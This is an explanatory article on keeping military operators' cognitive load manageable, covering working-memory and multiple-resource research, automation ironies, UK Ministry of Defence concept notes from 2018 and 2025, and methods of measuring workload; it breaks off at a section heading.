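# Keeping military operators' cognitive load manageable: the UK goal, the evidence and the ethics

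## What cognitive load is and how fast machines change it

Cognitive load, or workload, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Psychologists and engineers study it wherever people run complicated equipment, including in aircraft cockpits, power stations and military command posts. It is a practical problem for armed forces because drones, sensors and targeting software can deliver information faster than the people who must act on it can absorb it. In May 2018 a UK Ministry of Defence concept note described automated analysis as essential to "achieving manageable cognitive loads" for commanders, operators and soldiers. An operator is anyone who controls, supervises or acts on the output of a military system, from a drone pilot to a targeting analyst.

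A drone operator might have four screens, each showing live video from a different aircraft. She has to spot vehicles, remember where she saw them, monitor each aircraft's engine readings, listen to the radio and report to a commander. None of these jobs is especially hard by itself, but doing them together runs into limits of memory and attention that psychologists have been measuring since the 1950s.

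### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person keeps ready for use from moment to moment. The best-known estimate of its size comes from the psychologist George Miller. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reported that people who hear a list once can repeat about seven items. They can repeat roughly nine binary digits or five one-syllable words, even though a word carries far more information than a binary digit. Miller concluded that memory holds a certain number of "chunks", which are units the person already knows. A beginner in radio telegraphy hears each dot and dash separately. With practice, the operator hears letters, then words, then phrases, and can remember much more of the message. Similarly, an experienced analyst may see six trucks as one convoy, while a novice sees them separately.

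Nelson Cowan's review *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) put the limit at three to five chunks, below Miller's seven, which it treated as a rough estimate. Cowan's *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015) gives about three for adults who must attend to all the items at once, and prints emails in which Miller welcomed the correction. Miller suspected that people reached seven by silently rehearsing the start of the list and adding an echo of its end. Experiments that block silent rehearsal fit this account, because people then recall about three chunks however long the list is, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. An operator talking on the radio also has little chance to rehearse.

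How much people can hold in mind also depends on the kind of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites an experiment in which people could hold four or five colours in mind but only one or two shaded cubes. Figures moving through a street on video are probably more like the cubes, though this is an inference from simple shapes.

Researchers still disagree about what happens when working memory reaches its limit. Some think it has a fixed number of places, so any further item is lost. In that case, the operator at the four screens would forget one vehicle altogether. Others think capacity spreads more and more thinly over everything, until some memories are too vague to use, so the operator would remember all the vehicles badly. There is less dispute about the cause. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a growing consensus that the limit comes from limited attention.

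### Why some tasks collide and others do not

If attention were a single pool, any two tasks of equal difficulty would interfere equally. They do not. Driving while listening to the news is much easier than driving while reading it. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), explains the difference by dividing mental capacity along four lines:

- perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from choosing and carrying out an action;
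- spatial material draws on different resources from words;
- hearing draws on different resources from sight;
- within sight, the sharp central vision that reads text and recognises objects is separate from the wide peripheral vision that senses movement and orientation.

Two tasks interfere more when they share more of these resources. Using different resources reduces the interference but does not eliminate it, since even listening and looking share some perceptual capacity.

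Wickens turns this into a simple score. Each task gets 0, 1 or 2 for difficulty, and the pair gets one more point for each of the four lines on which both tasks need the same thing. The total runs from 0 to 8. For example, at the desk of video screens, adding a second difficult feed to the first scores the full 8, because both are hard and both need central vision, spatial thinking and the same stage of processing. Adding an easy radio message instead scores about 4. In a driving simulator, a version of the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards under different side tasks. It failed to predict how well they kept in lane, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others. Wickens also says the model can rank arrangements but cannot establish that a given one is good enough. It can give a designer a reason to prefer speech to text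 for the operator's messages, but it cannot show how many feeds are safe.

*Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) describes a US Army-funded experiment close to the example. Thirty-six student pilots flew one simulated drone and then two, or two and then one. They steered to assigned targets and reported what they saw there. On the way, they searched the camera picture for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges for faults. One group had only visual displays, a second heard alarms and spoken instructions, and a third had automatic steering.

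| Condition | Bunkers spotted, one drone | Bunkers spotted, two drones | Faults noticed, one drone | Faults noticed, two drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual displays only | 57% | 40% | 85% | 73% |
| Speech and sound alarms | 45% | 28% | 92% | 98% |
| Automatic steering | 92% | 79% | 93% | 83% |

When pilots flew two drones, sound alarms cut the time they took to notice a fault from 10.9 seconds to 3.9. The alarms didn't improve the search of the camera picture, which pilots still had to do by eye. That search improved greatly with automatic steering, which removed a visual task. The groups were small and contained different people, so the differences between groups are less certain than the direction of the effect within each group. Adding the second drone barely affected steering or reports on assigned targets in any group. Pilots instead got worse at noticing things they hadn't been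 told to expect at a particular place.

### Too much load and too little

Part of load is plain time. Utilisation is the time that tasks require divided by the time available, and above 1 the person cannot do all the work. If each of the four feeds needs 20 seconds of looking in every minute, then:

utilisation = (4 × 20 seconds) ÷ 60 seconds = 1.33

The sum assumes that the operator does one thing at a time. Wickens and colleagues give the example of a pilot who needs 20 seconds to adjust the throttle and 10 seconds to bank the aircraft. Done in sequence, the tasks take 30 seconds, but if the pilot can do the easier one alongside the other, both may be finished in 20. With 25 seconds available, utilisation is 1.2 if the tasks are done in sequence and 0.8 if they overlap. It is safer to assume that an operator watches several video feeds in sequence, because central vision can be on only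 one screen at once.

Overload occurs when tasks demand more attention, memory or time than a person has, so the person does some badly or drops them. Human-factors researchers call the boundary between spare capacity and overload the "red line". There is no single scale of demand on which to draw this line, a problem Wickens lists as unsolved, so researchers make do with questionnaires, side tasks and bodily sensors.

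People past that line behave in fairly consistent ways. They narrow their attention, which the literature calls cognitive tunnelling. In an earlier run of the drone simulation, sound alarms helped pilots catch faults during ordinary flight but not while they were zooming in on a target. The pilots could hear the tone but did not turn to it. Wickens and colleagues could not tell whether the pilots chose to finish what they were doing or were unable to break off. People also shed secondary tasks, as the bunker figures show. That can be sensible, but operators do not know what is about to appear on the screen they choose to neglect.

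Others go back to habit. In *The New Equipment is Here, Now Comes the Hard Part*, Hawley and Swehla (2018) drew on five years of US Army exercises in which brigades tried out new command-post networks. Staff under stress frequently returned to older tools they trusted. The new equipment also added load, because whenever it failed or confused its users, they had to stop thinking about the battle and think about the software. The evidence is field observations and interviews, without a control group, but the pattern recurred over many exercises. Where the older method is gone or too slow for the situation, staff may find it easiest to fall back on whatever the machine suggests.

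Underload is the opposite state, in which a task demands so little that attention drifts and the person is slow to respond when needed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Spare capacity therefore does not guarantee that an operator will notice the unexpected. Wickens calls it the ideal state because it lets a person deal with unexpected events, but an operator who has watched four empty roads for hours has plenty of it and may still miss a car.

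### What automation takes away and what it adds

Giving some of the work to a machine can relieve overload, as the automatic steering in the drone experiment shows. But Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation often changes the load instead of simply reducing it. Her paper is about factories and other process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest. The remaining tasks tend to be difficult and may have little to do with one another. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that human variability, which designers treat as a liability, also makes their usual solutions work.

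Suppose software now scans the four feeds and marks every vehicle it classes as military. The operator's job changes from searching the feeds to monitoring the software, checking its results and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring when little is happening. Bainbridge adds that operators will not watch an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and that making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can be used to detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken.

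A computer that follows fully specified rules can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what grounds she should overrule it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Trying to check the computer may also give the operator more work than before. In one study that Bainbridge reports, overall performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

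Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can come from lack of time as well as from laziness or blind faith. If the software marks a vehicle every ten seconds and a proper look takes thirty, checking every mark would take three times the time available (a utilisation of 3). The operator will either fall behind or approve most marks at a glance.

The third addition is the sudden handover. To take over well, the operator needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge uses the term "working storage" for much the same thing, the predictions and decisions about the process that operators have already made and keep in their heads. These take time to build up. Operators in manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their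 shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been supervising and must suddenly take over has to act on minimal information.

The operator also usually has to take over because something has gone wrong. She then needs more skill and less load than usual, but her skills have faded from disuse. She may not have noticed the problem earlier because the automatic system compensated for it until it no longer could. In the video example, the software might lose track of several vehicles in smoke. Within seconds, the operator would go from having almost nothing to do to searching four pictures she has not been following.

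Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a failure must be dealt with. If it can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down. If it develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For the cases between, she recommended frequent practice on simulators, and observed that systems that seldom need a human may need the most spending on training. Most awkwardly for anyone who buys automation for speed, she advised that if a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that person can follow, even when a faster way exists.

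## The UK goal of "manageable cognitive loads"

British defence officials were looking for ways to help overloaded operators before manageable load became an official goal. In December 2016 the Defence and Security Accelerator, a government body that pays outside researchers and companies to work on defence problems, offered up to £6 million in its *Competition* (2016) for research into better ways of analysing and using data. One part of the competition, *Challenge 3*, dealt with operators' "cognitive capacity". The accelerator wrote that people in demanding jobs were reaching their cognitive limits, and that their information was often incomplete or wrong as well as plentiful. It wanted people and machines each to do what they did best, which would require considerable improvements in how they interact. This was a call for research proposals, so it set no limit on workload, and the government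 has since archived it as out of date.

Seventeen months later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) set a goal of "manageable cognitive loads" for the whole force, including commanders and their staff, the operators of vehicles and aircraft, soldiers fighting on foot, and support staff. In paragraph 2.8, the ministry named three technologies as essential to this goal, which were data fusion (combining data from many sources into one picture), automated analysis and visualisation.

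### What a concept note can require

A concept note describes how armed forces might fight in future, so that planners know what to research, try out and buy. Doctrine describes how they should operate now, and officers learn it and apply it with judgement. Neither is as binding as the ministry's internal rules, which its staff must follow, or a technical standard, which a supplier must meet once the ministry writes it into a contract.

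Each kind of document would address concern about cognitive load differently. A concept note might call for displays that are easy to use. Doctrine might advise a commander on how many units to direct at once. A contract could require a company to show that trained operators using its display notice nine out of ten faults within five seconds.

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, then the UK Ministry of Defence's think tank, produced Joint Concept Note 1/18. The note was meant to guide the development of the future force and help frame policy on automation, and its intended readers included scientists, equipment buyers and commanders. It sat beneath the ministry's *Future Force Concept*, which gave the main guidance for all future force development. A concept note can therefore influence the equipment soldiers eventually receive, but it does not entitle an overloaded operator to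 extra help.

The ministry's 2018 note covered only the period to 2035 and assumed narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. The ministry wrote that the note's assumptions and conclusions would no longer hold if a machine could one day do everything a human brain does, and do it equally well.

### More data than the staff can process

The argument for the goal starts with British command systems, which in 2018 depended on large numbers of staff in fixed places and on computer systems that were expensive to move. Replacing paper with electronic workflows had given those staff more information but made headquarters less mobile. The amount of data was also growing. A single Reaper drone flight already produced 20 to 40 laptops' worth, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, and future sensors would produce far more than people could process without automated support.

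The ministry was partly responsible for this problem. Its equipment programme would collect more data, but there was no matching increase in automated analysis and no single system for sharing the results. The ministry warned that armed forces in this position might not benefit from their better sensors.

In the near term, the ministry thought that existing machine learning and visual analysis software could do much to keep cognitive loads manageable, with purpose-built AI for tasks such as analysing video and sound. In the longer term, it wanted software agents to filter, combine and classify all incoming data and so remove "paralysing information overload". The user would see a three-dimensional picture containing only the useful information. For the drone operator with four video screens, this might mean one map with a few marked vehicles.

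The ministry's reasons for this goal were operational. It listed lighter physical and cognitive loads among the ways to outmatch an opponent, along with better awareness of the situation, more efficient supply and better protection. It also expected automation to speed up decisions and allow smaller headquarters. In a later chapter it discussed law and accountability, but it did not argue there that an overloaded person is less fit to decide about the use of force.

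An operational goal can also compete with other operational goals. Suppose that twenty staff each have 72 minutes of work to do every hour, a utilisation of 1.2. Automation removes a third of the work, cutting utilisation to 0.8. If the headquarters then shrinks to fourteen people, each has about 69 minutes of work an hour and is overloaded again. A faster pace has a similar effect because it leaves less time for each decision. The ministry wanted lighter loads, smaller staffs and quicker decisions, but did not say how much of the saving should go to each.

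### When automation hands the work back

In paragraph 3.9, the ministry called it "simplistic" to assume that automation must make understanding easier or let a commander direct more units without effort. Automated systems cope badly with situations outside their design. Some fail outright, while others detect that they are reaching their limits and call on a person to intervene, usually at a moment of high stress. That person may not have been paying close attention and may have no time to work out what is wrong.

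Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants 35 years earlier. The UK Ministry of Defence's examples were the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which it called a textbook case of skill fade, and lessons from incidents with the US Patriot missile system. Like Bainbridge, it criticised designers who automate what they can and leave the rest to people. It expected such systems to be cheap but less resilient or effective.

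One of the two suggestions in paragraph 3.11 for avoiding this is to design jobs around searching and exploring, because people are more engaged when they are looking for something than when they are watching a machine. The ministry cited no study for this claim, although it fits the evidence that people monitor automatic systems poorly. But the ministry also expected machines to take over searching, since it predicted that they would increasingly outperform people at recognising objects and patterns. If software finds the vehicles in the four video feeds, the operator is left with monitoring, the task that holds her attention least.

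The other suggestion is that systems should measure commanders' and operators' workload, adjust how they present information, and "take on work where operators become overloaded". This is adaptive automation, in which a system takes on or hands back work according to the state of the person or the task. It is the note's most specific proposal on workload, and the ministry wrote that systems "will also need" to do this. The ministry did not explain how to measure workload, what level should trigger help, or whether an operator could refuse that help.

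Taking work away from an operator also creates work for her later. If the software takes over one video feed when she is busiest, she stops following it. When her load falls and the feed comes back, she has to find out what she missed before she can use it. If the system switches too readily, she could spend much of her time on these handovers.

### Changing how closely people control machines

The UK Ministry of Defence expected a future force to contain many more machines than people. In paragraph 4.10, the ministry tied span of control, the number of systems or units one person can direct at once, to mental capacity. Leading people takes effort, but a limit would remain even if a commander directed only machines. An operator who is fully occupied with flying a basic drone, or with the unexpected behaviour of a sophisticated one, may have no capacity left to think about the wider mission.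 The ministry wrote that people quickly reach the limits of multitasking, citing British trials in which operators handled several systems at once.

Its solution, in paragraph 4.11, was to let operators change how closely they control each machine. For example, if one of an operator's four drones has to fly through difficult terrain, she increases the automation on the other three and "parks" them on low-risk tasks, such as circling an area, while she flies that one herself. If a parked drone runs into trouble, she needs an alert early enough to understand the situation, decide and act.

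That last condition is the hardest to meet. If she needs 40 seconds to understand what the parked drone is doing and 20 seconds to correct it, an alert that comes 30 seconds before a collision is too late. She would need still more warning if two alerts came at once. The warning she needs depends on the task and on how much she already knows, and the ministry gave no figures. The parked task also has to stay low-risk. A drone circling an empty road may need close attention as soon as a convoy appears.

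Varying the level of control also creates a new task, because somebody has to notice that the load is changing, choose which machines to leave alone and judge the risk of doing so. The ministry presented this as the future form of mission command, the practice of giving subordinates freedom to act within a commander's intent. It insisted that judging risk would remain a human responsibility, but that responsibility would fall to the same people whose mental capacity the arrangement is supposed to protect.

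Sharing machines between operators could relieve some of the pressure. The ministry proposed a pool of drones and ground robots. Whoever best understood the situation could take the machine that suited the task and release any they no longer needed. What each person could do would be limited. For example, someone on watch in an operations room could not fly a complex aircraft but might, with permission, briefly take over its camera to point out a target to the pilot. The controls would have to be simple because many different people would use them, and should "impose low cognitive loads". At each transfer, the new user would also have to learn what the previous one knew.

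### Trust and the illusion of a decision

Reliability also affects load. In paragraph 4.18, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that as each operator takes on more machines, trust in the whole system falls rapidly if its automation becomes less reliable, and that low trust then adds to the operator's workload. It cited a 2003 workload analysis by Dixon and Wickens, who worked on the drone experiment with sound alarms and automatic steering.

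People spend more time checking machines they do not trust. If an operator needs five seconds a minute to check each of four trusted drones, checking takes up a third of her time. If she doubts them and spends 20 seconds on each, she needs 80 seconds in every minute. The number of drones one person can supervise therefore depends on the drones' reliability as well as her abilities.

Higher trust in a machine reduces the operator's cognitive load, whether or not that trust is justified. The ministry listed four things that affect trust: understanding of how a system works, its predictability, familiarity with it, and the context of its use. Familiarity raises trust because people become more confident in a machine after seeing it work many times, but according to Bainbridge, this is also when they stop monitoring it effectively. An operator who has stopped checking may report a comfortable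 workload while automation bias leads her to accept the machine's mistakes.

In paragraph 4.19 the ministry warned of a more subtle risk, that AI might filter information so that only one choice looks rational, creating "the illusion of a human made decision". For example, an analyst might see a building, two armed men going in and a recommendation to strike. The software has left out earlier video of a family entering because it ranked it as less relevant. The analyst has legal authority, plenty of time and a light workload, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to reject the recommendation.

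This warning applies to the ministry's plan for reducing load. The three-dimensional picture in chapter 2 of the note reduces load by leaving information out. Some filtering is unavoidable, since nobody can watch every feed, and an analyst with too much video to watch might have missed the family anyway. But a filter reduces the analyst's load by limiting in advance what she will consider. Whether she can still make a real choice depends on what the filter removes and whether she can find out what is missing.

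The ministry asked for standards, testing and certification, and for effective ways to show "meaningful human accountability". It did not specify what a filter must always show or require it to let users see what it had removed. Measuring workload alone would not reveal that a filter had removed something the analyst needed, because the analyst's load would still look manageable.

### What "manageable" leaves open

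The 2018 note does not measure cognitive load or set a threshold above which it stops being manageable. Its glossary defines artificial intelligence and automated systems but not cognitive load. Paragraph 4.14 comes closest to a test, stating that any assessment of a force should include how effectively it uses people's mental and physical ability. The ministry expected this to go with adaptability, so a team that could act quickly and adjust to change would count as well designed, but it gave no scale for either quality.

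The missing definition matters because the same person's load can be judged manageable or not depending on the test. The pilots in the drone experiment steered about as well with two aircraft as with one, but they spotted fewer bunkers. A buyer who tested only steering would have called the load manageable, even though it was too high for a commander who needed to find the bunkers. Measuring how hard the pilots felt they were working might have led to a different conclusion again.

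The omission of a numerical limit is defensible. The note covered everyone from infantry soldiers to headquarters staff, using equipment that in many cases did not yet exist. A single limit for all of them would have been arbitrary, and researchers have no common scale of demand for setting one. The ministry itself doubted that anyone would find universal design principles for such varied machines. A concept note can leave out the limit if somebody later sets one for each job and piece of equipment.

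### From the Army's plans to the 2025 concept note

In 2022 the British Army set out its approach to robotics and autonomous systems. It wanted viable systems in its light brigade combat team by 2025 and wide use across a division by 2035. It also aimed to reduce the cognitive burden on soldiers and commanders, and expected this to increase the pace of operations. The Army described three kinds of human-machine team and predicted that the burden would fall as technology and trust developed.

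| Kind of team | What people do | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced | Control machines as tools | Significant |
| Integrated | Give machines tasks | Reduced |
| Supervised | Supervise machines that outperform people | Minimised |

The prediction is plausible for routine work, since giving a robot a destination takes less effort than steering it, but much less certain for supervision. The ministry had warned four years earlier that people struggle to stay attentive while monitoring, and that they must take over the machines' hardest problems under stress. A supervisor may have a very low average load and still be overloaded during the two minutes that matter most. The lighter burden was an aim, since the Army's document was a draft statement of aspirations. The Army called the benefits it listed illustrative and promised to test and quantify them through demonstrations and experiments.

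Research continued alongside these plans. Like the earlier competition, the Defence and Security Accelerator's 2023 *Competition Document* invited proposals, in this case for better interfaces between people and machines, including AI that helps with tasks and decisions.

The UK Ministry of Defence returned to the subject in *Command and control in the future* (2024), a series of five unedited information notes introducing the themes of a joint concept note promised for late 2024. Command and control (C2) is the military term for how commanders direct forces. One note covers how people and machines make decisions together. Another, Houghton's *The concept of C2 as a capability* (2024), describes command and control as centred on people and dependent on several lines of development, including training, equipment, personnel and organisation. On that view, better software cannot solve overload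 if a headquarters has too few trained staff or divides work poorly. The notes were discussion papers, so they could not impose a workload requirement.

The promised concept note did not appear in 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (September 2025) is evidently its replacement, since the ministry lists all five information notes among the documents behind it. By then the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre had become a new organisation, and the publication had a new title, Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25. Notes of this type are "intended to influence" operations and the development of equipment and forces, according to the ministry's web page for the publication. The 2025 note only covers the period to about 2030, because the ministry considered anything later highly speculative.

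The 2018 note was mostly about too much data. In 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence also worried about too many decisions reaching one person. It wrote that staff who continuously feed information up to a commander create a single point of failure and risk "cognitive overload through excessive decision-making demands". It wanted leaders to direct less and enable their staff more, with people close to the action making decisions.

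This could help a senior commander considerably, but it would move some of the load down the chain of command. The ministry also wanted tactical commanders to have authority over capabilities from other domains, which might include aircraft, satellites or cyber operations as well as troops on the ground. A junior commander with that authority has more options to understand, and less time and fewer staff to consider them. Whether total load falls depends on training and support. The ministry called for both but did not say how much would be enough.

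In the 2025 note, the ministry asks the armed forces to review which tasks algorithms and AI could automate to "reduce the workload" of command staff. A person would keep overall control and accountability. One proposed tool would record the reasons for decisions, look for inconsistencies in people's reasoning and point out relevant law. It might expose the kind of one-sided choice the ministry warned about in 2018, but it might also interrupt people, because the ministry imagined it adding charts and comments to live conversations. Wickens's model would predict a conflict, since listening to the comments uses the same verbal resources as the discussion.

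The ministry also wanted back-up ways of working to reduce vulnerability and "overload", although it did not specify whether it meant overloaded people or networks. It recommended regular practice with limited information and poor communications. Without such practice, staff who have relied on automated analysis would have the added load of relearning manual work during a crisis.

### Where the goal stands in 2026

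The goal of manageable cognitive load has outlasted most of the documents around it. The UK Ministry of Defence has archived the *Future Force Concept* and withdrawn *Future of Command and Control (JCN 2/17)*, an earlier note with which it had aligned *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018). *Human-Machine Teaming* is still available as guidance on its web page, and in 2025 the ministry listed it among the publications underpinning its new concept. Neither concept note makes the goal a requirement.

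The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review adds to the pressure on operators. In a 2025 note, the UK Ministry of Defence drew on the review for the idea that military effect now comes from networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems that share data. The ministry also called for a "digital targeting web" that could rapidly connect any sensor to any weapon. The points it took from the review concern NATO, cooperation across government and the flow of data, and none concerns workload. Faster connections can spare staff from passing messages by hand, but they can also give the people who judge possible targets more of them to assess and less time for each.

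A binding limit would have to come from elsewhere. The ministry has a publication on dependable AI, JSP 936, and human factors standards for suppliers, JSP 912 and Defence Standard 00-251. Rules like these, or the contracts that use them, are the natural place to state which task an operator must manage, under what conditions, and how many errors are acceptable. But they are only weakly connected to the concept notes. The ministry's security manual is the only JSP among the publications it lists as underpinning its 2025 note.

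At the end of the 2025 note, the ministry suggested a study that could produce more specific requirements. It would examine what command and control needs to provide for particular jobs, including targeting and air defence, where an overloaded operator can kill the wrong people or fail to stop an attack. The ministry said it had not committed to carrying out the study.

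## How an operator's load is measured

Anyone who wants to limit the load on an air-defence operator or a targeting analyst first has to measure it. Researchers can't observe mental load directly, so they infer it by asking operators how hard they are working, testing how well they perform, recording their physiological responses, or calculating the load from a description of the task. These methods often give different results for the same person doing the same job.

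Workload is hard to measure partly because the field has no agreed definition of it. In *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature* (2007), written for a NATO report, the Canadian defence researcher Cain notes that people use "workload" for the demands of a task, the effort someone puts into it, and the consequences of trying to meet those demands. When an operator gives up on a hard task, her workload is still high if the word means demands but low if it means effort.

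### Asking the operator

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at the agency's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. NASA now calls it the "gold standard" for measuring subjective workload. After a task, the operator rates six things:

- mental demand, meaning how much thinking, searching and deciding the task required;
- physical demand;
- temporal demand, or time pressure;
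- performance, meaning how well she thinks she did;
- effort, meaning how hard she had to work to do that well;
- frustration.

The operator marks each rating on a line divided into 20 equal intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100. The performance line runs from excellent at the low end to poor at the high end, so a poor rating raises the total.

She then looks at the six scales two at a time and picks the one that contributed more to the load of this task. Six scales make 15 pairs. The number of times she picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the overall score is:

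workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose the operator with four video screens fills in the form after an hour's work.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 15 | 1,070 |

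Her weighted score is 1,070 ÷ 15 = 71.3. The plain average of the six ratings is 320 ÷ 6 = 53.3. It is lower mainly because it gives physical demand, which hardly matters to someone sitting at a desk, as much weight as mental demand.

Weighting can also produce different scores for people who gave identical ratings. If a second operator ranked the six sources in reverse order, the same ratings would give her a score of 35.3. NASA's manual for the index, which drew on more than 40 experiments over three years, justifies the weights on the grounds that different tasks load people in different ways. It reports that the scores vary less between raters than a single overall rating does.

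Cain is less sure that the comparisons are worth the extra work. Weights that change from task to task also make it harder to compare one job with another. Many researchers skip the comparisons and report the plain average, so readers need to know which method produced a score. People also misread the reversed performance scale. The HRI Scale Database, a university catalogue of questionnaires, rated the index at 38% against its guidelines for developing scales (*NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, 2025). It gave credit for defining workload and explaining where the questions came from, but not for the number of people used to test the first set of questions. The low mark reflects how the developers built or documented the index and does not prove that the scores are wrong.

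The operator usually gives her ratings from memory, which seems to matter less than one might expect. NASA's manual reports that in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, ratings people gave while watching a replay closely matched those they had given during the task. The greater problem is that one rating covers a long period. If she watches quiet roads for 55 minutes and then loses track of three convoys in the last five, a moderate score for the hour won't show how hard those five minutes were.

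British researchers developed two other scales that suit military work. The Bedford scale, from the former Royal Aircraft Establishment, asks a pilot up to three yes-or-no questions: whether he could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. His answers narrow a ten-point scale to a group of ratings, and he chooses among them by how much spare capacity he had. A 3 means he had enough for all desirable additional tasks, and a 10 means he had to abandon the task. Test pilots can use the scale in the air, and the boundaries between the groups give an engineer something close to a pass mark. But the rating does not record what caused the load or how long it lasted. The ratings are also ranks, so the gap between 3 and 4 may be smaller than between 7 and 8, which makes an average of several pilots' ratings hard to interpret.

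On the Defence Research Agency Workload Scales (DRAWS), operators give separate ratings for the demand of taking in information (input), thinking about it and responding (output), and for time pressure. Zero means no load and 100 means fully loaded, but operators may go above 100 if they feel they had more than they could do. If an operator gave 110 for input and 20 for output, a designer would have reason to work on the displays and leave the controls alone. Cain found no information about validation of the scale itself.

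Self-report is also better suited to evaluating decision aids than improvements to a control stick, because people notice heavy demands on their memory more readily than the demands of a well-practised movement. And an operator who thinks she could lose a flying job by admitting to overload has a reason to under-report it.

### Testing what capacity is left

Experimenters can count the vehicles an operator misses, the targets she misidentifies or the seconds she takes to respond. These results matter in themselves, since her job is to find the vehicles. But good results do not show how hard she worked to achieve them. People meet rising demand by trying harder, and their performance may hold steady until they have no more effort to give. An operator may find every vehicle whether she watches one feed or three, even if she is comfortable with one and at the limit of her ability with three.

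Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) write in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing prepared for the Pentagon's testing office, that a human-machine team may complete its mission even though the person performed poorly. Testers who record only mission outcomes can therefore miss a weakness. The briefing lists workload as one of many human measures, alongside trust and situation awareness, and also recommends measuring how work moves between the team's members.

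Adding a second task can reveal load that doesn't show in an operator's performance on her main job. In the more common version, she protects the main job and does the extra task when she can. Suppose she must press a key whenever a small light appears beside the screens. If she takes half a second with one feed and a second and a half with three, the additional feeds have used up capacity, even though she is still finding every vehicle. In the other version, she must keep up the extra task whatever happens, and researchers make it harder until the main job suffers. The more difficulty they can add before that point, the more spare capacity she had.

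The extra task has to compete for the same mental resources as the main job. On Wickens's account of separate mental resources, a tone would be a poor test for someone watching video, because she could respond to it promptly even when the video took all her visual attention. But if the two tasks are too alike, the extra one interferes with the main job. People also need to practise the two tasks together, since managing both takes effort of its own. They may also change how they do the main job to fit the extra task in, so the result no longer reflects the job as they normally do it.

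Adding an artificial task to measure load could be dangerous during real operations, so Cain prefers an embedded task, a low-priority duty that is already part of the job, such as answering a routine radio call. The bunker search in the drone experiment was an embedded task. Such a measure rarely transfers to another job, because a drone pilot's delay in answering the radio can't be compared directly with an analyst's delay in closing a file. The pilot's delay could also be caused by a bad radio link.

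### Reading the body

Sensors on the body can record continuously, without the operator having to stop and fill in a form. Researchers infer load from the changes these sensors detect in the heart, eyes, skin or brain. The table includes electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull to estimate oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface.

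| Signal | Usual change under mental effort | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability (differences in the time between beats) | Smaller differences | Breathing, posture, movement, heat, fear |
| Pupil size | Wider pupils | Light, fear, tiredness |
| Eye movements and blinks | Longer looks at fewer places, fewer blinks in visual tasks | Screen layout, dry air, tiredness |
| EEG | Stronger slow "theta" waves at the front of the head | Blinks, jaw and neck muscles, movement |
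| fNIRS | More oxygenated blood at the front of the brain | Head movement, blood flow in the scalp, acceleration |
| Skin conductance (sweat) | Higher conductance | Heat, movement, fear |

Light, fear and acceleration can change a sensor's readings more than mental effort does. When an operator switches from a night camera to a bright daytime picture, her pupils shrink however hard she is thinking. A soldier under fire has a racing heart even if his task is simple. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a review from Canada's defence research agency, cite a centrifuge study of 141 pilots in which a measure of oxygen at the front of the brain fell by about 15% when acceleration made them lose consciousness. A drone operator on the ground doesn't face that acceleration, but light, temperature and fear can still affect her readings.

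Resting levels also differ between people and can change markedly in one person over time. To interpret an operator's heart rate, researchers therefore need to compare it with her own baseline, ideally from the same deployment. Chan and colleagues consider heart sensors well established, with moderate evidence from operational flying, but note that no universal thresholds exist for interpreting their readings. They find strong experimental evidence for EEG, fNIRS, skin conductance and eye tracking, but only low to moderate readiness for operational use.

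Some signals take too long to measure in a short crisis. One measure of heart-rate variability, which compares slow and fast rhythms, needs several minutes of data. When researchers calculated it for flight manoeuvres lasting about a minute, its consistency from one manoeuvre to another was 0.007, where 1 is perfect.

### What happens when the sensors meet a new person

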